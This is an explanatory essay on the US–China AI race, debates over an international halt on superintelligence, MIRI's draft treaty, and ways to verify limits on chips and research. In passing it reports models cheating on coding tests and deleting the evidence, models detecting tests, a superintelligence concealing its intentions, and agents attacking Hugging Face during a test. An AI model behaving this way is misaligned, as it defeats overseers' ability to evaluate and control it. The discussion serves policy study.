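Dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks powerful AI would remove this limit. A government could use it to watch every citizen, read all their messages, and send drones after its opponents. Aschenbrenner said that no dictatorship has ever been permanent, but that one with a perfectly obedient robot army might be, since it wouldn't face coups or popular revolts. He said he believed in democracy because he didn't know what the right values were, and wanted people to be able to discover and correct their mistakes.

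Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat of this kind because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Second were democracies that are competitive in AI. They would need AI to defend themselves, but it takes so few people to operate that a government might get around the laws and customs that stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens. He wanted to ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Third were undemocratic countries with large datacenters but no frontier labs of their own, and fourth were AI companies.

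His ranking supports the case for democratic leadership but also shows that the case is incomplete. An American victory might give superintelligence to a president or chief executive who abused it. It might also do little for people in China, where Amodei thought AI-enabled repression was possibly the default outcome. He pointed out that a government could repress its own people even if no country could dominate the others, and he hoped that a dominant coalition of democracies could limit such abuses. Aschenbrenner also wanted the democracies to win, but would then have offered China a guarantee of noninterference in exchange for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

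Few people in this debate deny that an authoritarian superintelligence would be terrible. Critics object that its owners might lose control of it, in which case their politics would hardly matter. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark wrote that if America and China race to build AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), "the only winners will be machines". Bauschard noticed that when Amodei writes about misalignment he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey the Chinese government. Amodei can consistently worry about both, because either could happen. But the argument for staying ahead works only if careful developers are much more likely than others to keep control of what they build, and they won't be if alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time.

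### How much time does a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner thought that having a two-year lead instead of a two-month lead "could easily make all the difference". America could use a two-year lead to delay for six months at a critical moment, or to spend much of its compute on alignment research, but with only two months it would race as fast as it could for fear of China. In his 2025 interview, Amodei similarly imagined being two years ahead and spending six months of that lead on safety.

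The actual lead is much shorter than that. If American labs are seven months ahead and spend six months on safety, they will have one month left. The labs are closer to the tight race both men feared than to the comfortable lead they wanted. Even a long enough lead would only give developers the chance to be careful, and they might use it to get further ahead instead.

Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He thought nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons and neither could win by building a few more. By contrast, a country that cheated on an AI treaty and got a few months ahead might win everything. He still wanted an international agreement, but thought America should offer one once it was clear that China would lose.

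Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib gave nearly the opposite advice in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, should probably run. If both start at the beginning and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

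To see why, let p be the chance of winning, W the value of winning and L the cost of losing, both compared with keeping things as they are. Running beats cancelling only if

pW > (1 − p)L.

If a country has a 95% chance of winning, racing makes sense even if losing would do almost 19 times as much harm as winning would do good. If the chance is 50%, racing makes sense only if the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing. Since the loser might face permanent domination or destruction, Goldstein and Salib thought that two evenly matched countries should prefer to cooperate. They saw the news that China was catching up as a reason to race less, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder.

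They also considered races with momentum, in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. That could happen if AI speeds up its own development. They argued that the first steps are then worth the least, so two countries that are level gain little by trying to pull ahead, and each can match the other's spending. But a country that plans for the longer term might still spend on the first steps to reach the more valuable later ones.

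Their reasoning works only if the race can be cancelled. If winning and losing are the only options, they agree that both sides should "run like mad", so their argument depends heavily on whether China would sign an agreement and keep to it. They suggested a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control for the two governments, which would reduce the danger that one country dominates the other. But they wanted the laboratory to stay at the frontier, and it would not give alignment researchers more time unless its owners also agreed to slow down.

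### Holding China back

Amodei told ChinaTalk that America could stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding China back, and that holding China back leaves more time to be careful than speeding up does. He therefore supported export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and the machines that make them.

After DeepSeek released its models, Dario Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China got the chips, both it and America would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China didn't get them, only America and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

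Amodei disagreed with the many people who thought DeepSeek had shown that export controls didn't work. He cited reports that the company had about 50,000 advanced chips, some probably smuggled and others bought while the rules still allowed it. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that controls would send more business to Huawei, its Chinese competitor. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the decisive period to be over by 2030.

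The results so far are mixed. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to grow greatly. By late 2026 the top American labs had about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. But the American lead in models has hardly changed. Amodei thought DeepSeek's model was close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older, and recent estimates put China's lag at around seven months. These estimates use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests Chinese labs have found ways to keep up without as many chips.

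### Would slowing down give the lead away?

Amodei said in the 2025 interview that if America slowed down on its own, China would "just jump ahead". A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis tested this claim. It estimated that Chinese labs were about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American work.

On one view, Chinese labs are drafting behind American labs, like a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, where there is less wind. Much of this drafting is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese labs can also use methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs will have less to copy and may slow down too.

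The figure of 13 to 14 months combines two estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had on average come out about seven months after American models of similar ability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated from past trends that 16 times the compute should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. Adding those 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13.5.

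ChinaTalk argues that both numbers are probably too low. Epoch counts from public release, but American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the real lead might be two months longer. The Institute for Progress counted only distillation and left out other kinds of drafting. It also had little evidence, mainly experiments that DeepSeek had published, and other estimates vary considerably.

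The analysis covers two scenarios. In the first, the government restricts the resources companies can use to develop AI, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects America would then lose a large part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so if a lab loses half its compute, its capability falls by much less than half.

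A simple calculation shows how much of the lead might be left. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and every doubling adds the same amount, then each doubling adds 3.25 months. The last two columns use different assumptions about drafting: that it always gains China 6.5 months, and that it recovers half of whatever lead compute provides.

| Compute American labs keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting gains 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
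|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because labs that are almost level have less to copy from each other. On either assumption, America could halve its compute and stay ahead. But these are one-time cuts. If America froze its compute and China's doubled every year, the sixteenfold advantage would be gone in four years. So the numbers support a limited American slowdown much better than a halt.

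In the second scenario, labs keep building models but test each one for longer before releasing it. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese labs also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. Customers would see the gap between American and Chinese products shrink, but ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even grow. American labs would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

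The author acknowledges that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Delays would give labs more time to stop criminals from misusing a model. But they would not protect anyone from a model that did harm while still inside the lab, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

ChinaTalk's conclusion also depends on Chinese labs continuing to learn from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If this reduction lasts, America's lead should grow, which would leave more time for safety. But delaying releases would then deprive Chinese labs of less, because the safeguards would already have cut off most of what they used to copy. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Although labs can hide a model's reasoning, they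 can't easily hide the code it writes for customers, and Chinese labs can train on that code.

Others suspect that Chinese labs owe more of their progress to their own ingenuity than ChinaTalk's analysis allows, and would keep advancing without American models to follow. ChinaTalk doubts this because American labs can run more experiments, and there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to make discoveries faster. If the sceptics are right, an American slowdown would shrink the American lead by more than ChinaTalk expects.

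The author thinks the findings strengthen the case for America to regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. A long enough slowdown would still let China overtake America, so the findings don't completely refute Amodei. But "if we slow down, China wins" is too simple, even on his own view that America can safely give up part of a lead.

### A careful country and a careful company

People who want careful developers to lead often conflate two races, one between America and China and one between companies. Amodei's "race to the top" refers to the one between companies. America could beat China with its least careful lab in front, which would satisfy people who mainly fear Chinese power but alarm those who mainly fear misaligned AI. Anthropic could also lead the American labs without changing the gap between America and China.

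In the 2025 interview, Amodei said a race to the top might work among Western companies because they are all subject to the same laws, or could be. When one company voluntarily adopts a safety practice, rivals that refuse to follow look careless, and regulators have a reason to act against them. He didn't think this could work between America and China, because no government has authority over both. He hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods, but he had no way to pressure it.

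By this account, a race to the top depends on companies fearing regulation. If they are sure no law is coming, they have less reason to copy a rival's expensive safety measures, though they might still copy them to attract staff or customers.

Amodei gave an example a year later. In mid-2025 Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. Amodei reported that some other companies, but not all, had added classifiers too. He worried that companies would remove them to save money, since no law required them. He didn't show that the other companies had copied Anthropic, and they may have had their own reasons.

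Rivals can copy a leading company's models as well as its safety practices. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese labs had made about 16 million exchanges with its models to copy their abilities. One company, MiniMax, made roughly 13 million of them. Most of MiniMax's exchanges were about coding, the skill AI systems need most to build their successors. If following behind American labs lets China close about half of the lead America would otherwise have, then a careful American lab that advances the frontier also helps the developers it wants to stay ahead of.

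## Why do others want an international halt?

Supporters of an international halt start from the same facts about the race: careful developers are only months ahead, and their work helps the developers behind them, so staying ahead can't protect anyone for long. They therefore want governments to stop the most dangerous work everywhere at once. Their argument has four premises, and critics differ on which ones they reject.

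| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably align superintelligence with present methods. | Belrose, who thinks alignment is going fairly well, and Amodei, who thinks careful developers can build AI safely |
| If alignment fails, people may not get another chance. | People who expect society to build defences and adapt, as it has with other dangerous technologies |
| In a tight race, developers don't have time to find out how to do it. | Aschenbrenner, who hoped America could get a two-year lead and spend part of it on safety |
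| One careful developer can't hold back the rest. | Amodei, though only for Western companies, which he thinks can push each other to copy safety practices |

Someone could accept all four premises and still oppose a halt. The premises imply that the world would be safer if every developer stopped, but states might not be able to make that happen. Aschenbrenner feared misaligned AI and still called a treaty fanciful. States might also do harm by trying, and Belrose thought enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. So supporters also need to show that a halt is achievable and wouldn't be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent.

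### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the best-known case for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will kill everyone on Earth, and they say they mean this literally.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) explains why he expects alignment to fail. Programmers write a fairly small piece of code, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI talks like a person. Nobody knows what the numbers mean, and the finished AI does things that nobody chose. Engineers usually deal with this kind of ignorance by trial and error. But some methods that control today's AI would probably fail on something much smarter than people, and a superintelligence might hide its intentions until it was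 ready to kill everyone. Recent models can usually tell when someone is testing them, and some may cheat on a coding test and then remove the evidence. So developers can't rely on tests to predict what a superintelligence would do later.

Yudkowsky also argues that only a worldwide ban would work. If Hassabis closed Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay the same disaster, unlike preventing one coal power station, which reduces global warming a little. When politicians asked him about their proposal for a national ban on new datacenters, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a rule to the proposal against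 exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations.

Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty. He said anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

Critics mostly attack the book's first premise, that alignment will fail. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument a chain of thought experiments and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) thinks their case depends on matters nobody has settled.

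Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so both sides have to argue from weaker systems. When a model cheats on a test, its developers have clearly failed to get the behaviour they wanted, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that present methods are unreliable. Such cheating is much weaker evidence that developers will fail to fix the problem in time, and weaker still that everyone would die as a result.

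### A case that needs less certainty

People can support a halt without believing the book's title. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. The four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which designs policies for preventing dangerous AI. They point out that governments already strictly regulate much smaller risks. Nuclear regulators, for example, guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

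Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

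A simple calculation shows how far these numbers go. Let p be the chance of extinction without a halt and q the chance with one. If L is the harm done by extinction and C is the cost of the halt, the halt is worthwhile when

(p − q)L > C.

If a halt would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 4%, it is worthwhile as long as extinction is more than about 17 times as bad as the halt. Most effective altruists think extinction is far worse than that. So someone who thinks AI will probably go well can still want a halt.

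But the argument needs q, the risk with a halt, to be well below p, the risk without one. If a halt collapsed and a secret project built superintelligence anyway, the risk might be as high as before. A halt also has to be better than alternatives such as pacing. If pacing would cut the risk from 10% to 5% at a low cost, and a halt would cut it to 4%, extinction would have to be 100 times as bad as the halt's extra cost to justify choosing the halt. This explains how Amodei can accept a risk of 10–25% and still oppose a halt. Christiano gives a higher number and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down further.

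Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so developers might only find out after training a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as what companies train, which would be much more intrusive. Chips would also have spread to more places, making them harder to track. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti similarly urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026).

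MIRI itself makes the stronger claim. *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. But people can support MIRI's agreement based on the weaker argument, or because they worry about war, unemployment or the misuse of AI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 open letter, which had called for a six-month pause, with a second one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

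The signers of the call to ban superintelligence disagree about much else. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 names from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

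The institute also polled the public. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports that 64% agreed with the ban and 5% supported the status quo. The institute had an interest in the result because it was campaigning for the ban, but the gap is very large.

The statement could attract so many signers partly because it leaves the hard questions open. It doesn't mention a treaty or explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The proposed ban would cover only superintelligence, so a company could keep training larger models and claim that none of them was superintelligent yet. The signers agree on a goal but might disagree about any law or treaty meant to achieve it.

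### What the draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 to show how such a ban could work. It has 15 articles, each with a commentary. They call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

**Purpose (Articles I and II).** Each state promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from building it. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so states must also stop work that brings superintelligence substantially closer. The draft is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but is stricter. States with nuclear weapons promise under that treaty not to help others get them, while the draft's members must also help to stop others from building superintelligence, or at least not get in the way. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.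 Officials can't safely test for that ability, so they would treat any unauthorised development above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

**The core members (Article III).** The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work, and in an emergency its director could change the limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. The proposal estimates that if the two countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, and the proposal suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

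**Training (Article IV).** The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer does.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shows inspectors its code and data first, uses only approved methods, and needs permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
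| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The technical body could allow exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

These limits would keep new training runs well below the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the maximum. One reader of the draft, citing Epoch AI, put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the maximum.

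**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, states would have to put every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, under monitoring in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large datacenters could stay where they are. States would update their list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

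The draft sets the limit at 16 chips to match its training limits. With good efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group with unmonitored chips would need a long time to break the ban. The same reader thought this was too strict and suggested allowing 64 chips. One author replied that the disagreement arose mainly because the reader was thinking of training runs as large as today's biggest, while the draft bans far smaller ones.

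Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips, and the Council could limit yearly production. Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

**Existing AI.** Under the proposal, people could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The proposal therefore treats a ban on using them as unenforceable and limits further training instead.

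The rule on existing models is the most outdated part of the draft. It allowed their use because, as of August 2025, that didn't seem to bring superintelligence much closer. The draft warned that if models could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control their use too. Amodei now thinks AI systems have begun to improve their successors. If he is right, a treaty signed today might have to restrict some of the models that the draft allowed.

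**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** States would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. People could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs. Each state would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Foreign officials could interview researchers and place auditors in risky organisations.

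**Enforcement (Articles X to XII).** To detect cheating, states would rely on their own intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. A state accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or in an emergency, a member could take "Protective Actions" to stop a state from building superintelligence, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing datacenters. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat ended, and it could not annex territory.

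States that did not join the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could still rent computing power in monitored datacenters abroad. Access to chips is meant to persuade most states to join.

**Changes and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits were still low enough, and members would review the agreement every three years. The agreement has no end date, so that the world is ready for a pause lasting decades in case five years is not enough. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.

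### Is the research ban too broad?

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include restrictions because better methods would gradually undermine the limits on chips. According to the estimate they use, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, officials who started by tracking groups of 16 chips would have to track groups of about five after one year and about two after the second. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

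Some people who want a slowdown think the ban would do too much damage to alignment research. One critic on LessWrong agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but didn't want to assume that it must. He argued that besides time, alignment researchers need money, computing power, and capable models to experiment on and use as assistants. He wanted AI development to continue as long as people could confidently control the AI.

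The authors consider this an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level AI might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and AI that could solve it might be too dangerous to build. Developers would also need to know that their AI assistants were either aligned or safely under control, and the authors doubt anyone could be confident of that. Another defender of the draft pointed out that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power if they needed it.

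Officials would find it hard to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because the same work has done both in the past. Christiano, who has spent his career on AI safety, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique also made ChatGPT possible. Under Article VIII, an official would have had to decide whether to ban that research. One author told a reader that the team didn't yet have good answers about the article's details.

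Another group of researchers would rely on chips alone. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which is the problem the research ban is meant to solve.

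The strength of this objection depends on how much help people can safely get from AI that is more capable than today's. A ban would deprive alignment researchers of their best tools if such AI could safely help them a lot, but they would lose little if it were too dangerous to trust.

### Can members force other countries to obey?

Yudkowsky has defended the use of force since 2023, when he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Many people accused him of encouraging violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he answers that he meant force used by states under a law that everyone knows in advance, so any country could avoid an airstrike by not building the datacenter. He opposes attacks by individuals, which he says would frighten people and wouldn't stop AI.

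He applies the rule even to a country with nuclear weapons. If North Korea built an unmonitored datacenter with stolen chips, he would want America and China to warn it clearly and then destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it. But if he is wrong, enforcing the treaty would have caused a nuclear attack, and the disaster it was meant to prevent might not have happened anyway. People who think superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone may accept that risk, but it is much harder to accept for someone who supports a halt because of a 10% chance of extinction.

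One reader of the draft thought it politically wild to impose rules on countries that hadn't signed, and asked why any superpower would give up power it might never get back. An author replied that states would adopt the agreement only if their leaders were already very worried about superintelligence. He argued that staying out would then be unattractive, because a country outside the agreement would be unable to get chips or would risk having its AI projects disrupted. He added that he had little expertise in withdrawal terms. Abecassis, another author, compares the agreement to the military alliances that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

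That comparison suits countries that share the fear. A country that doesn't share it might see America and China keeping the best chips for their friends and threatening everyone else. The draft's safeguards may not reassure it. The Executive Council is supposed to review every attack, but because it acts by consensus, America or China could probably block any decision against itself if it bombed a datacenter without good reason.

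### Would governments ever agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that there was no political will for their agreement in 2025, because neither America nor China was worried enough. Some readers thought this made the plan unrealistic. One blamed American politics more than rivalry with China, arguing that the government and the leading labs had already decided to win the race and wouldn't stop while they were ahead. Another, who had taken part in war games about such agreements, reported that they often broke down.

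In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would keep to a treaty and help enforce it. This is plausible, but supporters first have to convince leaders of the danger, and leaders who put the risk at 10% might not behave like people who expect to die.

The draft proposes starting with openness and other ways of building trust, then adding stricter limits as support grows, because governments aren't expected to accept everything at once. An earlier research agenda, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed that countries build an "Off Switch" before halting. The Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions they would need to restrict dangerous AI.

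Careful, controlled development would need many of the same measures as a halt, since its supporters also want America and China to trust each other enough to track chips and limit training. One defender of the draft therefore argued that its political difficulty is a weak reason to prefer controlled development, because the two plans differ mainly in the last few steps. A critic who favoured controlled development thought a halt was probably a bit harder to achieve politically. But he wasn't sure, because people who dislike technology in general might prefer a halt to his plan, which would let AI automate much of the economy.

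## Could the United States and China agree, and check that each complies?

Even leaders who feared superintelligence might refuse to sign a treaty that the other side could secretly break. Supporters therefore have to answer the objections that China would refuse to sign and that it would cheat if it did. Better monitoring would help address cheating, but it might do nothing to persuade China to sign.

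Some kinds of monitoring need only inspectors with permission to enter buildings. Others need technology that nobody has finished building.

| What inspectors would check | What they could miss | When they could start |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories' production and sales records | Chips that smugglers moved or a state hid before the count | At once, if the factories cooperate |
| Data centres, by counting chips and installing cameras | Sites that nobody declared | At once, with permission to enter |
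| Satellite images and electricity use | Small sites, or sites inside ordinary factories | At once |
| Signals from chips that report their own location | Chips whose secret key someone has extracted | After engineers make chips harder to tamper with |
| The work that declared chips are doing | Forbidden work disguised as something else | After years of development, for most methods |
| Labs' staff, code and messages | Labs that nobody declared | At once, with permission to enter |
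| Reports from whistleblowers and spies | Small, loyal teams | At once |

### Counting the chips

A model is easy to copy and hide, but training a large one takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which they warn may be hard to find. They add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper at MIRI, and Scher later helped write MIRI's draft agreement.

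Owners would first declare how many chips they have. Inspectors would then visit the data centres to check the numbers and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the main chipmakers also hand over their production and sales records, so that inspectors can compare the total with what owners have declared.

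This comparison is only as accurate as the records. If factories had made ten million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, ten thousand could still be missing, enough for a serious secret project. A state could most easily hide chips before the treaty, while nobody was counting, so starting to keep records early would help.

Chips could also report where they are. Servers in several countries would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could use it to make a device somewhere else answer as if it were the chip.

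### Checking what the chips do

An owner can declare all its chips and still use them for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a register of their jobs, let inspectors verify as many as possible, and then show that the unverified chip time is too short for a violation.

Compliance is harder to check when the limit on training is lower. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about two years, or 32 chip-years. A data centre with 10,000 H100s does 10,000 chip-years of work a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of that work to rule out one illegal run. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs so far, the data centre couldn't exceed it in a year even if it used every chip.

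Inspectors could verify a computing job by running part of it again, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. They could also try to recognise training from the chips' power use, though a determined state could probably disguise the training. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with everything else. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

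Another option is a tamper-proof processor beside each chip, which would record the chip's memory so that inspectors could compare it with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they surveyed would also need years of development. But they concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often work without the new technology.

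The proposal in AI Frontiers relies almost entirely on access to labs. Under "whole-lab inspection", an idea from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs. They could read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and question employees, but they couldn't change anything. Many labs already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use those systems. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, although those inspectors work for their own government.

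Whole-lab inspection would reveal labs' best methods to their main rival. The article answers that spies can already steal most of those secrets. This is probably true of some secrets, but an inspector who can read everything learns much more than a spy who has to choose what to steal. A country that wants to preserve its lead would give part of it away, and its rival would keep what it had learned even if the treaty collapsed. Whole-lab inspection therefore suits governments that are more afraid of the technology than of each other.

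### Why research is harder to monitor than chips

MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as chips, so inspectors would have to monitor both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including whistleblower rewards and sting operations.

Much AI research needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable", and MIRI's draft would require owners to declare only clusters at least twice that size.

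Researchers working in secret would have trouble finding out which of their ideas are useful. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the researchers would need more chips to test them, and a larger cluster is easier to find. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on monitored chips. A state that discovered a better method in secret then couldn't use it in its largest data centres without revealing it.

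People are another weak point for a secret project. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch. He guesses that making the work illegal would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Governments could also pay informers, as the American financial regulator does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer asylum to informers and their families.

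This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over research. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, but once AI can replace the experts, it will need only chips and a capable model. AI systems don't defect, and a state can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. Close monitoring of AI systems would meet fewer legal objections than close monitoring of people, but governments can only monitor the systems they know about. An agreement signed before AI automates most research would therefore be easier to check than the same agreement signed afterwards.

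### A hidden cluster

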